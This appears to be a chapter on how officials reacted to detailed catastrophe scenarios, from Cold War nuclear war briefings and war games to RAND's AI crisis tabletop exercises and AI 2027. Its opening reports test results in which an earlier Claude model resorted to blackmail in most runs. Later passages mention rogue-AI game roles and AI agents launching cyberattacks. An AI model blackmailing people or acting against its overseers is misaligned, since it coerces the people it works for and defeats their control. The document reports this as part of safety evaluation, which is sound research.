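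The blackmail tests are a small example of a warning that worked. Researchers published an alarming scenario, and Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has passed that test perfectly, whereas an earlier one resorted to blackmail up to 96 per cent of the time. But it is easier to get a model to pass a famous test than to make it trustworthy. Claude Sonnet 4.5, trained on situations much like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than later models. Anthropic says its checks can't yet rule out that Claude would choose to do something catastrophic on its own.

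## What officials did when shown catastrophe in detail

Anthropic could act on its blackmail tests because the people who read the results also controlled how the company trained Claude. Few readers of Herman Kahn or *AI 2027* have that kind of control, but presidents, ministers and legislators sometimes do. Kahn wrote, in a passage that Wohlstetter reproduces, that Western governments' capacity for wishful thinking about military matters was "almost without limit". Declassified records show what several leaders did after analysts described a nuclear war to them.

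### Two briefings for Kennedy

On 20 July 1961, during the Berlin crisis, President Kennedy and the National Security Council heard the annual report of the Net Evaluation Subcommittee. This small secret group, mostly senior military and CIA officials, estimated what a nuclear war would do to each side. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) publishes parts of what Kennedy heard. The analysts imagined a Soviet surprise attack in the autumn of 1963, starting with submarine missiles fired at American bomber bases. The attack would kill 48 to 71 million Americans outright, and dangerous fallout would reach 45 to 71 per cent of American homes. Within a month, 67 million people would be dead in the Soviet Union and 76 million in China.

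Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, called the briefing "an awesome experience". He recalled in his memoirs that Kennedy once turned to him and said, "And we call ourselves the human race." According to the Archive, Kennedy may have said this after the briefing.

Kennedy told those present to keep the meeting secret, and the surviving notes are so brief that historians have disagreed about who was attacking whom. The American Prospect (1994) published a memorandum by Vice President Johnson's military aide that mentions "a surprise attack in late 1963" and took it as evidence of an American plan to strike first. The Archive rejects this because the subcommittee's summary describes a Soviet attack and officials outside the subcommittee drew up the war plans.

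On 13 September Kennedy heard a briefing on the real plan, SIOP-62. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961) contains the text of the briefing. American forces could send 3,267 nuclear weapons against 1,060 aiming points in the Soviet Union, China and their allies if they had fourteen hours to prepare. Much of the briefing covered routes, timing and the order in which aircraft would arrive. The released text says only that even an attack confined to military targets would cause casualties of "many millions". Censors removed the charts, so Kennedy may have seen more. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) also gives estimates of 104 million Chinese and 2.3 million Polish deaths under the same plan.

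The Joint Chiefs warned Kennedy that carrying out only part of the plan would involve grave risks, and assured him that carrying out all of it should let the United States "prevail". The July briefing covered the deaths but included little about how an American attack would work, while the September briefing mostly covered the workings of the attack and included little about the deaths.

The war plan that took effect in 1962 gave the president more choices, including one that spared cities. But Robert McNamara had asked for a study of alternatives in March 1961, before Kennedy heard either briefing. Kennedy asked Congress for shelter money in July, five days after the first briefing, but he had already asked for an increase in May. Both men were probably looking for alternatives already, and the briefings gave them further reasons.

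Carl Kaysen, one of the aides looking for alternatives, wrote a plan for a surprise attack on Soviet bases that Kennedy and his staff briefly considered, according to *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr, 2001). He wrote it before the September briefing, so the briefing cannot have prompted it.

### How Eisenhower's limit led to overkill

There is much stronger evidence that a briefing changed President Eisenhower's policy. In November 1958 the subcommittee described a war in which 553 Soviet weapons killed 50 million of America's 179 million people. The American reply killed 196 million people in the Soviet bloc and China within thirty days. The analysts had assumed, on Eisenhower's instructions, that the United States would hit every city of more than 25,000 people. Gerard Smith of the State Department questioned the morality of this targeting. Eisenhower thought the amount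 of destruction was about right but opposed any increase, saying there was "a human limit" to what people could endure.

Eisenhower then asked for a study of which targets would best deter the Soviet Union. The subcommittee's staff compared military targets, cities and an "optimum mix" of the two, and recommended the mix. Eisenhower approved it in February 1960, and planners used it as the basis for SIOP-62, the plan that Kennedy inherited. Documents link each of these steps, starting with the president's reaction.

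Eisenhower's science adviser, along with some Army and Navy leaders, thought the resulting plan would destroy far more than necessary. The planners had asked for a 90 per cent chance of damaging each target, and 97 per cent for some of the most important ones. If each weapon independently has a 60 per cent chance of success, two weapons give an 84 per cent chance of destroying the target and three give 94 per cent, so a planner needs three to meet the 90 per cent requirement and four to meet the 97 per cent one. Each extra weapon adds fallout, even in the many cases where the first would have been enough.

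Kahn had warned in 1960 that the results of attacks were "not really mathematically predictable". The subcommittee's figures also gave officials confidence about which side would end up stronger. The 1958 report described 50 million American dead, then concluded that the balance of strength would favour the United States. The 1962 report reached a similar conclusion about two imaginary wars that began in Vietnam.

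### A stalemate and an angry secretary of defence

The Net Evaluation Subcommittee's 1963 report compared wars more systematically. It considered a hypothetical general war starting on 1 July of each year from 1964 to 1968, begun alternately by an American and a Soviet attack, with the main assumptions held constant. In these scenarios, neither country could avoid very severe damage, even by striking first.

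According to the minutes of a meeting on 12 September 1963, Kennedy concluded that the two sides had reached a "nuclear stalemate" and that striking first no longer offered an advantage. This is good evidence that a detailed study helped shape a president's view, although his national security adviser had given him the main findings beforehand. The war plan still included an option to strike first on warning of an attack. The subcommittee's director said rational governments would now find nuclear war impossible. Rusk answered that if both sides believed this, one might be tempted to push the other too far.

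The subcommittee next studied how to stop a nuclear war once it had begun. Colonel William Y. Smith, who read a late draft, predicted that some readers would think the study "makes the unreal seem possible" by suggesting that leaders could control a war at that stage.

In 1964 the subcommittee's staff reported that defending Western Europe without nuclear weapons would be harder than McNamara claimed. James Goodby, who worked on the report, remembered that McNamara became visibly angry during the briefing. The next day, McNamara proposed abolishing the subcommittee, arguing that Pentagon offices were doing the same work better, and President Johnson agreed. Goodby's explanation that the briefing prompted the proposal rests on his memory, but the timing fits.

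### Four cases for the Senate

In 1979 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised members on technical questions, published *The Effects of Nuclear War* for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Its analysts described four attacks of different sizes and gave a wide range of deaths for each:

| Attack | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|
| One city (Detroit or Leningrad) | 200,000 to 2 million |
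| Oil refineries, using ten missiles | 1 to 5 million |
| Nuclear forces, such as missile silos | 1 to 20 million |
| Many military and economic targets | 20 to 160 million |

The highest figure matches the last row of Kahn's table, where he gave a recovery time of one hundred years. OTA gave no recovery time. In the chapter of *The Effects of Nuclear War* that Atomic Archive reproduces, its analysts wrote that nobody could say whether the surviving factories would be enough for a recovery. They said the country would have to restore production before its stocks ran out, or it might return to "the economic equivalent of the Middle Ages". They thought organisation would be the hardest problem, since people would not leave home to work if looters might come, and owners might hide supplies that the government wanted to count.

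The report examines how one kind of damage would make another worse, which answers much of Rudolf Peierls's objection to Kahn. This approach also makes the report harder to use, because a senator deciding whether shelters are worth the money first has to choose which of the four wars to prepare for.

The report came out as the Senate was considering SALT II, a treaty limiting Soviet and American missiles and bombers. The Foreign Relations Committee narrowly backed the treaty that November, but President Carter asked the Senate to set it aside after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. In the 1980s Congress refused most of the money that President Reagan wanted for evacuating cities. There is no evidence that the report changed any votes. It would have given members arguments against evacuation, but so did Jonathan Schell, the nuclear freeze campaign and officials who advised people to dig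 shelters with shovels.

### Proud Prophet

In June 1983, five months before *The Day After* was broadcast, the Pentagon ran a secret war game called Proud Prophet with several hundred participants. Thomas Schelling, whom Kubrick had consulted about *Dr. Strangelove*, proposed it and led the umpires. Defence secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, the country's senior military officer, made the final American decisions through stand-ins. Weinberger feared that players would behave differently if they knew he was involved, and that a leak would alarm the Soviet Union.

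In the game, as War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy* describes it, the Soviet team attacked West Germany, first with a biological agent and later with troops and chemical weapons. When its forces began to break through, Weinberger ordered small nuclear shells fired at them. The Soviet team replied in kind, and each side moved on to larger weapons. The teams explained their actions over a hotline, but neither believed the other. Weinberger followed NATO's existing doctrine stage by stage until he ordered an all-out attack, and the game ended with half a billion dead.

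The political scientist Paul Bracken, who chronicled the game, reported that Weinberger and Vessey then abandoned several ideas, including early use of nuclear weapons and launching missiles on warning of an attack. They had expected the Soviet side to accept a ceasefire after a limited strike, but it did not. This is the clearest report of officials changing their minds after an exercise, but it comes mainly from one participant's book. The Pentagon has released the official account without its findings and their implications. NATO kept its doctrine of controlled escalation until after the Cold War and went ahead with Able Archer that November. Weinberger may have lost faith in the doctrine but been unable to change it.

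The game was also weaker evidence about Soviet behaviour than its players may have thought. Americans played the Soviet team, following Soviet war plans as American experts understood them, so its refusal to stop reflected an informed American guess about what the Soviets would do.

Popular accounts leave out such doubts. According to a passage reproduced in *Proud Prophet and how nuclear wars end*, every scenario in the game ended in the same destruction, however the war began. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Nuclear war games* (2024) describes a later game simulating a war between the United States and China. Researchers ran it fifteen times, and only three runs ended in general nuclear war. If the true rate is one in five, officials who played once would have an 80 per cent chance of not seeing that outcome. But fifteen runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the runs were independent,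 three out of fifteen would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 4 to 48 per cent.

### Officials rehearse an AI crisis

RAND has revived the method for AI. Girven, who described the programme for RAND's centre on the geopolitics of AGI, wrote that his team had run 52 exercises using nine scenarios. Each exercise lasts two hours and aims for "not prediction but preparedness". Players typically act as the president's senior advisers and must recommend a response. RAND's *Infinite Potential* covers six runs of the Two Moonshots scenario, in which China announces a $200 billion project to reach AGI within a year, and an American company says it already has AGI and asks Washington for help.

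In another scenario, AI agents launch a worldwide cyberattack. RAND found that players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the agents themselves. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 is meant for cases like this, but there is no sign that the exercise led to its creation.

In a third set of exercises, a virus that AI had helped to design escaped by accident. RAND ran the scenario ten times with 119 people, including senior officials.

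*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet ministers whose government had funded an AI model that criminals were using for cyberattacks. The ministers could put pressure on the model's developer, but doing so meant admitting their own mistake. In the second round, another company published an equally capable model with few safeguards, and the ministers had no similar leverage over that company.

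The officials spent much of their time debating whether they faced a national crisis, because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. They also could not test the model independently and had to trust the developer's account of it. RAND published these findings in the same month as the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI itself had failed to notice. A participant in an exercise described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* similarly complained that there was "no plan, no manual" for such a crisis.

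Officials learn what they lack from these exercises, but nobody has yet shown that a government acted because of one. In a year or two, researchers could check whether Germany, the Netherlands and France set thresholds and built their own testing teams sooner than similar countries that did not take part.

The AI Futures Project also runs tabletop exercises. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes one with about a dozen other players, in which the writer played a rogue AI opposite a president and a chief of staff. The organisers took the speed of AI progress from *AI 2027*, so the players could learn how hard it is to cooperate at that speed, but not whether progress will be that fast. In one version an unusually worried and competent American government arranged a pause and the humans won easily, while in another China had those qualities instead and the AIs won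 easily. An official who played only one of these games could draw the wrong lesson about how much a determined government can do.

### *AI 2027* in Washington

In May 2025 Vice President Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Some LessWrong readers thought *AI 2027* had failed, since Vance had treated a pause as a danger to America. Others were pleased that a vice president would discuss a pause at all.

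Vance's answer fits the story, in which the committee has the same worry. But American officials had worried about Chinese competition for years, so the story may only have confirmed his existing view. Two months later the administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by describing a race. By September 2026 Vance was talking about "really weird spiritual dark energy" around AI, according to Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026). He was answering a Christian podcaster's question about the end times, and his unease was about some uses of AI and about treating it as a person, which has little to do with Agent-4.

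DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*, reported a survey in which dozens of current and former officials saw at least a 10 per cent chance that humans would lose control of AI. Nearly half of those surveyed had worked at the Defense Department. But later that month Sanger and Volz, in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, found almost no substantive government response to the latest warnings. President Trump said he had no concerns about AI causing extinction, but feared what would happen if America did not "win AI".

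On 30 September Daniel Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on disaster management. He gave a 50 per cent chance that companies will automate all of AI research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He told the senators that a company with automated research would run groups of agents hundreds of times larger than the one involved in the attack on Hugging Face, and that the people in charge would be like a board of directors whose whole company consisted of AIs. Listeners had to imagine much less than readers of *AI 2027* do, since they already knew about the attack.

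His team had also offered governments advice in *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls it "a wish list". In the scenario, the American government makes only good choices, while other countries act in their own interests and sometimes try to thwart it. The talks that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September were a small step towards the scenario's deal, but neither government credited *Plan A*.

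### Cases, games and stories

A single story is the easiest of these formats for a busy official to finish, and the easiest to dismiss when one part turns out to be wrong. Sriram Krishnan's anger over the date in the title shows how a reader can judge a story by its least certain detail. A single story also describes only one future, so readers have to imagine the others themselves.

A report with several cases can show officials how much the effect of a decision depends on the assumptions behind it. In 1954 a forerunner of the Net Evaluation Subcommittee estimated how many Americans a Soviet bomber attack would kill in industrial areas. If the bombers flew high, evacuating the cities would cut deaths from 9.6 million to 4.4 million. If they flew low, evacuation would raise deaths from 3.1 million to 5.1 million. An official who had read only the first case would have had good reason to order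 an evacuation. But readers of such a report have to keep several sets of figures in mind, and may remember only a reassuring conclusion at the end, such as the claim that America would prevail.

In a game, an official has to make a choice and another player responds. This quickly exposes missing plans and missing legal powers, as it did in Europe. But the umpires decide what each choice leads to, and a player may later remember the umpires' judgement as though it were experience. Running the game several times with different umpires would make this less likely.

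OTA's 1979 report combined two of the formats by including a short story alongside its four cases. The story, by Nan Randall, is about Charlottesville, Virginia, which no bomb hits but which fills with refugees and runs short of food. OTA labelled it as fiction and put it in an appendix, so a senator could read it to learn what a shortage might be like and turn to the tables for the range of deaths. The AI Futures Project instead put the story first in *AI 2027* and the estimates in the appendices.
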